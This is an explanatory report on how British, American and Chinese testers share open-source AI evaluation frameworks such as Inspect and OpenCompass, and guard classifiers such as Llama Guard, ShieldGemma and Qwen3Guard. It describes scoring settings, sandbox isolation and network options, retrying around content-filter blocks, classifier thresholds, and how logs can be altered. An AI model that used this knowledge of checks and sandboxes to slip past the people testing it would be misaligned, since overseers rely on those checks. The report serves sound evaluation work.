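# Cross-border adoption of open-source AI safety evaluation frameworks and guard classifiers

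## Evaluation frameworks, guard classifiers and what a common standard would require

Evaluation frameworks and guard classifiers are two kinds of software that developers and governments use to make AI models safer. An evaluation framework runs tests on a model, scores the answers and keeps a record of each run. A guard classifier is a model, usually a small one, that reads a user's prompt or another model's response and labels it safe or unsafe. Governments, companies and laboratories in Britain, the United States and China publish both kinds of tools online, and anyone may download them, including institutions in rival states. Testers in the three countries can therefore use the same tools without any agreement between their governments, but it is harder to establish whether they are measuring the same thing.

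The main British tool is Inspect, an evaluation framework published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation that tests leading models before their release and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the US government's testing body within the standards agency NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it published its assessments of Chinese models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

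In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes the evaluation framework OpenCompass. Alibaba's Qwen team makes the Qwen models and the guard classifier Qwen3Guard. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, works on AI safety and on related exchanges between China and other countries. Chinese institutions present the network CnAISDA abroad as their counterpart to AISI. In the United States, Meta publishes the guard classifier Llama Guard, and Google publishes ShieldGemma.

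### Measuring a model and screening its text

An evaluation framework produces a finding about a model, for example that it solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the AI Security Institute's guide to its testing methods, describes the Inspect framework as a way to set up structured, repeatable tests, score them, compare models and keep detailed logs. The framework runs the tests and records the results, but the tester decides what to ask the model and how to interpret the score.

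A guard classifier assesses one piece of text, usually while a service is running. A company that offers a chatbot can pass each prompt through the classifier before the chatbot receives it, and each response before the user sees it. The classifier checks text against a list of hazard categories, such as violence or fraud, and may let through anything outside the list.

When a tester uses a guard classifier to mark a test, the classifier's mistakes affect the result. Suppose a laboratory sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model and has a guard classifier label the responses, because reading them all by hand would take days. If the model gave 100 harmful responses, and the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones, the laboratory will report 135. Suppose a second laboratory sends the same requests to the same model but uses a more lenient classifier, which catches 60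 and wrongly flags none. It will report 60, less than half the first laboratory's figure.

### What open release permits

Anyone who downloads an openly released tool can study it, change it and run it on their own computers without the publisher's consent, and usually without its knowledge. An evaluation framework is easier to study than a guard classifier because it is source code, which a programmer can read line by line. A guard classifier is released as open weights, the billions of numbers that are the model's parameters. A downloader can test how the classifier behaves, but cannot learn why it behaves that way just by reading the weights.

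AISI published Inspect under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone copy, modify, merge, publish and distribute the software, according to It's FOSS. The licence doesn't list any forbidden uses or users. In Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform*, the European Commission's open source observatory says the aim is to let AI actors globally run their own tests.

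Meta and Google attach conditions to their models. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* requires downloaders to log in to the hosting site Hugging Face and accept Google's licence, though the site processes these requests immediately. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibit a list of uses and reserve Google's right to restrict usage "remotely or otherwise". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to obey trade compliance laws and Meta's own use policy, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union, the only region Meta excludes by name. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reported that Meta attributed this to "regulatory uncertainties"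 around the EU's AI Act. The OSAI Index, which grades models by their openness, notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise the Llama 4 licence as open.

These conditions probably constrain users less in practice than their wording suggests. Google can sue a user, but it cannot remotely disable software on a machine it does not control, and a California court order would have little effect on a laboratory in Shanghai. Open release also leaves the publisher without a record of its users, so most of what outsiders know about cross-border use comes from what users choose to disclose.

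*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "cooperation" only when parties at least acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals. A Chinese laboratory can install Inspect without doing either, so a download alone does not amount to cooperation.

### Why rivals might want the same measurements, and why they might not

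Governments that compete over AI know little for certain about each other's models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that this lack of verified information can fuel an arms race, and that a shared audit framework would give states a common vocabulary and benchmarks for risk. If a Chinese developer reports that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, an American tester with the same software, tasks and settings can repeat the test and see whether the result holds. If the model has open weights, the tester does not need the developer's permission.

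Testing also takes money and staff, and it can delay a release. Brundage and colleagues note that if only some companies undergo audits, the responsible ones bear the expense while the public stays exposed to risks from the rest. Their argument is about companies, but it also applies to states. A government will find it easier to hold its own developers to demanding tests if it can see that a rival's developers face the same ones.

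*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a harder version of this problem, in which the United States and China pause frontier development. Because both stop, neither falls behind the other, but each is still tempted to continue in secret. How long the pause can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. In the paper's model, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8 if that cost is halved, but not at all if it is doubled. These figures rest on assumed payoffs, not on records of how states behave. Monitoring would also have to detect secret development, which no test of a published model can do, so shared tests could reduce at most one part of the cost.

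Rivals have shared instruments before. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew exactly what the other could see. The precedent is encouraging up to a point, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, for reasons unrelated to the sensors.

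The opposing worry is that states will use test results to compete with each other, and CAISI's remit gives grounds for it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists among its tasks evaluating "U.S. and adversary SI systems", assessing the state of international competition, and working to ensure US dominance of international standards. Such a body can produce an accurate test, but a Chinese reader has reason to suspect its choice of tests and the timing of publication. A measurement that both sides accepted would also make an unflattering comparison more damaging, so a state that expects to score badly may prefer to have no common scale.

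A government can also withhold its results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The centre still publishes some material, and on 24 November it asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means the extra ability that a model gives its user. Foreign testers can copy the method from such guidance, but it contains no results for them to compare with their own.

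Security officials have a different objection, that a good test helps anyone trying to build what it measures. Bucknall and colleagues take this seriously for test methods, because a rival can use a reliable score for a dangerous ability to improve that ability in its own models, and the techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test may also improve its performance in use. They judge that cooperation on evaluation software such as Inspect would probably not carry these risks and would help countries interpret each other's evaluations. If they are right, software is the safest part for rivals to share, but on its own it does the least to determine what a test result means.

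### Five levels of agreement

"Using the same standard" can mean several things. One way to distinguish them is to consider two clinics in different countries that want to compare their patients' thermometer readings.

| What the two sides share | The clinics | AI testers |
|---|---|---|
| The same software | Both buy the same make of thermometer | Both run the same evaluation framework |
| The same tasks | Both measure under the tongue, not under the arm | Both give the model the same benchmark |
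| The same test settings | Both let the patient rest first and wait equally long for the reading | Both allow the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same instructions, and score answers in the same way |
| The same thresholds | Both call 38 °C a fever | Both demand safeguards at the same score |
| Acceptance of each other's results | Each treats a patient on the strength of the other's reading | Each relies on the other's test without repeating it |

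Testers who use the same framework can still run different tasks. Inspect, for example, gives access to over 200 ready-made evaluations, and testers can use any of them or write their own. Governments also have reasons to keep some tasks private. A test of offensive hacking may contain sensitive knowledge, and a model trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants. The software can also diverge, because an open licence allows each side to change its copy and keep the original name.

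Even when testers agree on the tasks and make no errors, their choice of settings can change the score considerably. If a model has a one in five chance of solving any given task on a single try, a tester who allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 20%. A tester who allows five independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Instructions also matter, and Bucknall and colleagues note that just telling a model to "think step by step" raised performance significantly on many tasks. The scaffold, the program around a model that lets it use tools and act in several steps, can affect the score too. Secrecy can make it hard to agree on these settings, because a state that has found a better way to draw out a model's abilities may not want to share it.

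Even if both testers arrive at 67%, one government may require safeguards at 50% and the other at 80%, so the same model would need them in only one country. The right threshold can't be derived from a benchmark because it depends on how much risk a government will tolerate, what other protections it has in place and, for harmful text, what its law counts as harmful.

Accepting another state's test results, which officials call mutual recognition, requires trust. Two states could agree on every detail of a test and still doubt each other's reports, since a tester might leave out bad runs, or a developer might submit a safer model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues use the term "treaty-grade verification" for assurance that holds even if the audited party takes every opportunity to deceive. They set out four levels of assurance for audits, and in January 2026 they considered the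 top two not yet feasible.

The levels do not have to come in this order. Two clinics with different makes of thermometer can accept each other's readings if both have checked their instruments in melting ice, which is known to be at 0 °C. Two governments could likewise rely on each other's tests while running different software, provided each had good grounds to trust the other's method. But AI testing has no such reference point, because no model's true level of danger is known beforehand. Testers who want comparable figures therefore have to match the software, tasks and settings instead.

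## How Inspect runs a test and which choices it leaves to the tester

Software is the easiest thing for two testers to match when they want comparable figures, because both can install the same version of Inspect in minutes. AISI released Inspect on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) said the release would allow for "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair at the time, wrote that AI needs coordination across borders and that open source can help bring it about.

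Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, says that JJ Allaire, the software developer who founded the programming tools company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical with the institute. Allaire (2024) wrote in *Case Study* that its main purpose was to give researchers, safety organisations, governments and model developers a technical infrastructure on which to work together. Allaire added that Inspect was made open source partly to build trust, since outsiders can check the methods for themselves. Although the code is open, settings that each tester chooses determine much of a score.

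### One run from start to finish

A test in Inspect is a short Python program that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs each question with a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer marks that answer against the target. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the framework's main guide, the question is how to store passwords securely. The target is strong hashing with salt, using an algorithm such as Argon2 or bcrypt. The solver instructs the model to reply in a few words as a security expert would, then sends the question. Because a right answer could be worded in many ways, the scorer uses a model to judge whether the reply matches the target.

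The tester names the model under test in the command that starts the run. Inspect can connect to more than 20 model providers and can also run open-weight models on the tester's own computers. The same program can therefore test an American model and then a Chinese one with no change to the questions.

Tests of agents, models that take actions over many steps, need more setup. The guide's example is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must search a Linux system for a hidden piece of text, the flag. For each challenge, Inspect creates a separate sandbox, copies in the necessary files and gives the model a description of what to look for. The model has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for running Python code. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the answer the model submits.

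A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a Docker container, that behaves like a separate computer inside the tester's machine. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, according to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The toolkit also has plugins for Kubernetes, which can run more complex environments, and for Proxmox, which provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Under AISI's accompanying protocol, testers decide separately how far to restrict the model's tools, how strongly to protect the host computer and how much network access to allow.

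This isolation is optional in Inspect. The Docker sandbox that it generates by default has no network access, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*. If testers replace that default with their own configuration, the model can reach the internet unless they block access again. Testers can also choose a "local" option with no sandbox at all. These choices can affect the score as well as safety, since a model with internet access may find a solution that someone has posted online. The sandbox's contents can also change over time, because the publisher of the default container image can move its label to a newer version. Two laboratories that run the same test months apart may therefore give the model slightly different systems unless both specify the exact image.

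Inspect's built-in scorers range from strict text comparison to grading by another model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers*. Suppose the target is "42" and the model writes "The answer is 42". A scorer that looks for the target anywhere in the output marks this as right, but it would also mark "142" as right. A scorer that requires the whole output to equal the target marks "The answer is 42" as wrong.

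Finally, Inspect writes a log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* lists its contents, including the model used, the solvers and their settings, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and every question with its answer and score. By default, the log also keeps the raw requests and responses for the first few calls to each model. The log is probably the most useful part of the framework for testers in different countries, because anyone who receives it can see how the tester obtained the score and read what the model did.

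However, a log does not prove a test's results, because a user can load it, alter it and save it again. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the old value and records who changed it and why, but users can bypass it. AISI warns users to retry only logs they trust, because resuming an interrupted run executes code named in the log. A laboratory that receives a log from a rival state can read it, but would be unwise to resume the run on its own network.

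### The ReAct agent

In the capture-the-flag example, the solver is Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, a general-purpose scaffold whose name combines reasoning and acting. The agent runs in a loop. The model reasons about what to do next and requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output, reasons again and requests another call. The loop ends when the model submits its answer through the submit tool or reaches a limit. If the model stops calling tools without submitting an answer, Inspect sends a message encouraging it to continue or submit.

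The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* recommends Inspect's ReAct agent as the baseline for judging more complex agents, and notes that hand-tuned agents have surprising difficulty beating it across varied tasks. If two institutions use it unmodified, much of their scaffold is the same, but either can change almost every part. For example, a tester can add to, rewrite or delete the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before it acts and to describe which tools it will call.

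By default, the agent stops when the conversation fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The tester can instead have Inspect drop or summarise earlier messages so that the model can keep working. The tester can also have the agent retry when a provider's content filter blocks a request. Retrying could matter a good deal in hacking tests, where a blocked request may otherwise cause a model to fail a task it could have solved.

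### From 30% to 83% on the same software

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on a single try, a tester who runs each task once will report a score of about 30%. With the same software, a tester who runs each task five times independently and counts it as solved if any run succeeds will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

A single Inspect log can yield both figures. Testers set the number of runs per task, which Inspect calls epochs, and choose a rule for combining the scores, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains. Inspect takes the average unless the tester picks another rule, and it can report several at once. For five runs of each task, the same model would get these results on average:

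| Rule for counting a task as solved | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs succeed | 0.3⁵ | 0.2% |
| More than half succeed | 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ | 16% |
| No cut-off, average of the runs | 0.3 | 30% |
| At least two succeed | 1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ | 47% |
| At least one succeeds | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83% |

Luck affects the score much less than the choice of rule does. If the model tries 100 tasks once each and solves 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%, using the Wilson method that AISI recommends for right-or-wrong scores.

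The UK AI Security Institute's own reports rely mainly on pass rates. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines Pass@k as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. This measure suits a test of hacking, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. A company that wants a model to process invoices would care more about the proportion of tasks it solves in all k runs.

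A reader who knows only one of the figures can't reliably work out the others. The 83% applies only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 30% of them and never solves the rest, it will score 30% however many tries it gets. Most benchmarks probably fall between these two cases, so converting one figure into another requires the results for each task, which are in the log but not in a published headline score.

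The ReAct agent has a separate setting for attempts, which is easy to confuse with repeated runs. It allows one submission by default. If the tester allows five, Inspect marks each submission and, after a wrong one, lets the model continue in the same conversation. Feedback that an answer was wrong may help the model, but the model may also repeat the false assumption that led to the error. All five attempts also share one message limit. The success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 83%. When two testers both report "five attempts", one may have used this setting and the other may have done five separate runs.

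### Limits, grading, language and thresholds

Testers usually cap how long an agent may work, because a stuck model can otherwise keep running at great expense. Inspect still scores a run that reaches its cap, and nearly always marks it incorrect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*. A low cap can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. The capture-the-flag example stops at 30 messages. Each action normally adds two messages, the model's request and the tool's output, so the model gets about 14 actions. Another example in the documentation allows 300 turns, each a single response from the model.

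The kind of limit matters as well as its size. A time limit counts the minutes Inspect spends waiting for an overloaded provider, so a model may get fewer steps if the tester has a poor connection to a foreign company's servers. Inspect also has a "working" limit that excludes most of this waiting. Testers can also set a limit in dollars, using prices they enter themselves. Under the same dollar limit, a model that costs a tenth as much per token as another can process about ten times as many tokens, which would favour cheaper models.

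For questions that a model must grade, the choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of limit. By default, Inspect has the tested model grade its own answers, but the tester can choose another grader. If an American and a Chinese developer each test their own model on the default setting, they will use different graders, and neither will know how much of the gap between the scores comes from the grading. Using the same grader for both tests removes this difference, but that grader may still be biased.

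Inspect lets a tester have several models grade the same answers and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how well the graders agree. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement among the graders and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An American and a Chinese laboratory could use it to check whether their preferred graders are interchangeable before comparing scores. Even if the graders agree closely, they could be making the same mistakes.

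The ReAct agent's default instructions are in English, so a tester who translates only the questions into Chinese gives the model a mixture of English and Chinese. Text-matching scorers can also reject a correct answer because it is in a different language from the target. If the target is "Paris", a scorer that searches for that text will mark 巴黎, the Chinese name for the city, as wrong.

Testers can also write their own measures of success. One example in Inspect's documentation calculates the share of answers that score at least 0.5, a cut-off that users can change. The log has no dedicated place for a risk threshold, which each government or company has to set for itself.

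Testers who agree on all of this still need to use the same version of Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's change log dates version 0.3.286 to 28 October 2026 and lists later fixes. One of these makes Inspect reject blank options in multiple-choice questions, because blank options shifted the answer letters. An older version could therefore mark a right answer as wrong.

### Ready-made evaluations and the Engineering Playbook

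Laboratories that each write their own code for a benchmark will probably end up with slightly different prompts and scorers. In late 2024 AISI, the British organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a shared collection of benchmarks that run in Inspect. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire named the "lack of shared standards of measurement" among the problems the project was beginning to address. The collection started with dozens of evaluations and now has more than 200, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. A tester can start either with a single command.

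Some benchmarks that run in Inspect come from Chinese companies. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's list of ready-made evaluations includes a 200-sample version of AutoCodeBench, a programming benchmark from Tencent.

A shared implementation removes many accidental differences, but someone has to check that it is right. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that in 2025 the automatic checks on Inspect Evals ran only basic tests, and people did the rest by hand. To save money, the maintainers validated new evaluations on random samples with arbitrary cost caps, which added noise and could miss important cases. They also had no standard way to run private test sets without risking a leak of the questions into training data. Governments that keep their most sensitive tasks secret would face the same difficulty if they shared them with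 each other.

*What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of one fixed version of Inspect Evals, distinguishes running an evaluation's code from reproducing a claim based on it. The claim often depends on things outside the code, such as what the maintainers know and how they treat missing results. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and five runs crash, one tester may report 40% and another may leave out the crashed runs and report 42%, even though the software runs correctly for both.

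Since 8 May 2026, new evaluations have stayed in their authors' own repositories, and the Inspect Evals register lists each one with a pointer to an exact version of the code. This helps testers run identical tasks, but the quality of each evaluation now depends more on its author. A Chinese laboratory could in principle list a benchmark in the register and keep the code in its own repository. The main collection is less open to outsiders. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, the London nonprofit that maintains the collection currently accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance and asks everyone else to report problems and upload logs.

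A framework and a set of benchmarks are still not enough for a large testing programme, which also needs computers, secure access to models and ways of organising the work. The UK AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 to describe how it handles these. As the AI Security Institute explains, the Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the framework for testing models.
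- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- Connect covers the system between researchers and model providers, through which an organisation can audit calls and control costs.
- Run covers the platform that researchers work from, including their machines and data.
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

AISI invites other organisations to use the layers as a model for their own platforms or to take only the parts they need, and links to open-source code where it exists. Scale may be the hardest layer to copy for cross-border testing. An institution that wants to test a very large Chinese model without sending its questions to the developer's servers needs enough computing power to run the model itself.

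### OpenCompass and the movement of tasks and logs

Shanghai AI Laboratory built OpenCompass in response to some of the same problems. The OpenCompass Team's *OpenCompass* (2026) lists inconsistent evaluation criteria and fragmented data and workflows among the obstacles to large-scale model testing. VIPS's *OpenCompass*, a teaching page, says the framework is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence and covers more than 100 datasets, and describes it as particularly strong on Chinese-language benchmarks. These include C-Eval and CMMLU, which test knowledge of many subjects. OpenCompass also has a public leaderboard, CompassRank.

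An OpenCompass run has three stages. In the inference stage the models produce their answers, in the evaluation stage the software scores them, and in the visualisation stage it gathers the scores into a table. According to OpenCompass's documentation, a component called the Partitioner divides the work into smaller jobs, and another called the Runner carries them out in parallel. This suits a laboratory running many models through many benchmarks. Inspect can do that too, but its guide gives more space to agents and their sandboxes.

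OpenCompass also leaves important choices to its users. The example table in its *Quick Start* has a column for the mode of each test. In "gen" mode the model writes an answer, while in "ppl" mode (short for perplexity) the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In the example, a small Meta model scores 21.55% in "gen" mode on SIQA, a test of social reasoning with three options per question. Guessing would give about 33%. The model probably often failed to write an answer the scorer could recognise, a problem "ppl" mode would have avoided. The table also lists a version code for each dataset, which helps users notice when they have run different versions.

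The laboratory has since moved further into testing agents. On 30 September 2026 it released AgentCompass, which supports more than 30 public benchmarks, according to OpenCompass's package page. It is a general toolkit for agents, not one specifically for safety. It treats the model, the benchmark, the scaffold and the environment as separate parts, so a tester can change one and keep the others. It supports more than ten scaffolds, including the American coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Inspect can also run both, so testers in London and Shanghai could give a model the same scaffold even if they used different frameworks.

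Tasks can move between the British and Chinese frameworks, but usually only in part. The questions and target answers of a public benchmark are ordinary data, and Inspect can read them from common file formats or from Hugging Face. The code around them is harder to transfer. Inspect and OpenCompass define prompts, solvers and scorers differently, so a programmer has to rewrite these parts for the other framework, which can introduce small differences. To check for these, the programmer could run the same model on both versions and compare the answers question by question.

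Logs are less portable. Inspect stores a run in a single log file, either in its own compressed format or as plain JSON, a common text format for data. OpenCompass creates a folder for each experiment, with subfolders for configurations, logs and the models' predictions. A tester who wanted to open an OpenCompass run in Inspect's viewer would first have to convert it. Other developers have written converters for Inspect's format, and Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to import Inspect logs into Docent, a program for analysing what agents do. For simple question-and-answer tests, two laboratories may be able to avoid a full conversion by exchanging the questions, the models' answers and the settings. Each can then apply its own scorer to the other's answers and check whether the scores match.

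## How guard classifiers decide what is unsafe

A guard classifier comes with a definition of harm, whereas Inspect leaves the tester to define success. Part of the definition of harm is a written list of hazard categories, which anyone can read. The rest comes from the thousands or millions of labelled examples used to train the model, which are much harder for outsiders to examine. Two classifiers that work in the same way can therefore differ on whether a text is unsafe.

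### Llama Guard and the written policy

Before Llama Guard, companies that wanted to screen a chatbot mostly had to use tools designed for online comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that these tools each enforced one fixed policy, ran only on their owners' servers and treated a user's request the same way as a chatbot's reply.

The Meta team instead fine-tuned a language model, which means that they trained an existing model further on examples of one task. They chose the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, because it costs less to run. For each check, the model receives a single text with four parts:

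- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's
- a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids
- the conversation
- the format in which to answer

The model then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under the category for criminal planning.

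A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token also provides a score for that verdict. Operators choose the score above which they block text. If a text scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 will block it but a threshold of 0.8 will not.

Inan and colleagues took prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published and had a Llama model reply to them. Meta's red team, the staff who try to make its models misbehave, labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses by hand, and three quarters of the pairs were used for training. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts, and suicide and self-harm for only 89.

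The team also altered some training examples to teach the model to follow whatever list of categories it receives. They deleted the category that a text violated and changed the text's label to "safe". A request for help with a burglary, for example, counts as safe if nothing on the list covers burglary. An operator can therefore add or remove categories without retraining the model.

Inan and colleagues said they wrote their own list of six categories because there was "no one standard". Meta later adopted categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 2 had 11 categories aligned with the MLCommons list, according to *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024), a page from the hosting company Featherless. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the next version as covering 13 MLCommons hazards plus one of Meta's own, the abuse of tools that let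 a chatbot run code. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, keeps these 14 categories and can judge images together with text. Meta made this 12-billion-parameter model by pruning a larger one, Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*.

Llama Guard's list of unsafe categories has changed since 2023, so two testers who both report using "Llama Guard" may be counting different replies as unsafe. For example, a chatbot reply that gives the wrong date for an election breaks no rule on the 2023 list, but it falls under "Elections" in Llama Guard 3 and 4.

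Language is a bigger obstacle for Chinese users. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* lists the languages Llama Guard 3 covers as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, which leaves out Chinese. For Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* advises users to keep the text in English and leaves testing in other languages to them.

Meta releases Llama Guard 3 and 4 under its community licences. Llama Guard 4 handles images, so Meta's refusal to license multimodal Llama 4 models to companies based in the European Union probably applies to it. If so, the licence prevents a laboratory in Paris from using it but not one in Shanghai.

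### How ShieldGemma turns "Yes" into a score

Google's ShieldGemma asks the model about one rule at a time. As Zeng, Liu and colleagues explain in *ShieldGemma* (2024), the instruction contains the text and a single principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". The software then computes a score from the probabilities of these two words, p(Yes) and p(No):

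score = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

In its own tests, the Google team set T to 1 and α to 0, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. It rises to 0.41 if T is 2, or to 0.36 if T stays at 1 and α is 0.1. Raising either setting moves the score towards 0.5. An operator with a cut-off of 0.4 would therefore flag this text with T at 2 but pass it with T at 1.

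Zeng and colleagues base the overall verdict on the highest score across all the harms, so each extra category gives a text another chance of crossing the cut-off. They warn that the model may be too cautious for some uses and advise operators to adjust the cut-off to suit their service.

ShieldGemma has versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2 models and distributed under the Gemma terms. Most of the training examples are synthetic. The team generated 100,000 examples with Google's Gemini model and added 20,000 variations and 14,000 items from Anthropic data. They selected 15,000 of these, mostly ones that an earlier Gemma model had difficulty classifying. Three people labelled each selected item, and the team used the majority label. They trained on 10,500 of the items to match the amount of data used for the first Llama Guard.

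ShieldGemma's developers also copied training examples, replacing one nationality, religion or other identity with another and keeping the label, so that the verdict would depend less on which group a text mentions. The generated examples are only in English and target only four of the six harms on ShieldGemma's list. The other two, violence and obscenity, appear in the data mainly by accident, so the model's verdicts on them are probably less reliable. A later model, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), screens images.

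### Rules supplied at the time of use

Llama Guard comes with a default list of unsafe content categories, which operators can edit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in 2025, instead uses a policy that the operator writes and supplies with the text to be classified. A company can therefore change its rules and enforce the new ones the same day.

Lin, Liu and colleagues, who built a competing classifier at Alibaba, object in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) that this design often makes the quality of the verdict depend on that of the policy. If the operator leaves fraud out of the policy, for example, the model has no rule against it.

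The same design lets a company in one country apply its own definition of harm with a model from another. When Lin and colleagues compared classifiers, they gave the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard the standards they had written for labelling their own training data. Their results therefore describe an American model applying Chinese rules, and could have been different with a policy from OpenAI.

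### Qwen3Guard

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that existing guard classifiers followed conflicting policies, and that the open ones could judge a response only after the chatbot had finished it. The team released Qwen3Guard in two versions, Gen and Stream, each available in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially. Unlike Google's terms, it has no list of prohibited uses.

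**Gen** follows Llama Guard's method. It reads an instruction, a list of categories and a conversation, then writes its verdict and any categories that apply. When it checks a response, it also records whether the chatbot refused the request. Its instruction uses the same tags as Meta's to mark off the categories and the conversation, and both limit the assessment to the last message with the words "provide your safety assessment for ONLY THE LAST". The Qwen team evidently worked from Meta's template or something derived from it.

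The main difference is a third label. Gen marks a text "unsafe" if most people would consider it harmful in most situations, "safe" if they would not, and "controversial" if the answer depends on the context or on whose policy applies. The operator chooses whether controversial texts count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). If Gen labels 100 of 1,000 prompts unsafe and 60 controversial, a tester using the same output will report that 16% are harmful in strict mode and 10% in loose mode.

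The training set has more than 1.19 million examples. To write prompts, the team gave language models sample prompts and keywords for each category. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the phrase "how to make" as unsafe. Models with safety training seldom write harmful replies, so the team used models without safety training to generate those replies.

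Several Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote. On a set that people had also labelled, these votes reached an F1 score above 0.9. That score measures agreement with annotators who followed Qwen's policy, not whether people elsewhere would accept the policy.

To find the controversial texts, Zhao and colleagues used a procedure with four steps:

1. They split the data into two halves.
2. On one half they trained two kinds of model with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one became stricter than the other.
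3. They had both label the other half, and marked a text as controversial when the verdicts conflicted.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

They then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct mistaken labels. In practice, "controversial" therefore means that a text is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe according to Qwen's models. The procedure didn't include a survey of where people in different countries disagree. A text that all the Qwen models confidently classify as safe gets that label even if an American or a German regulator would object.

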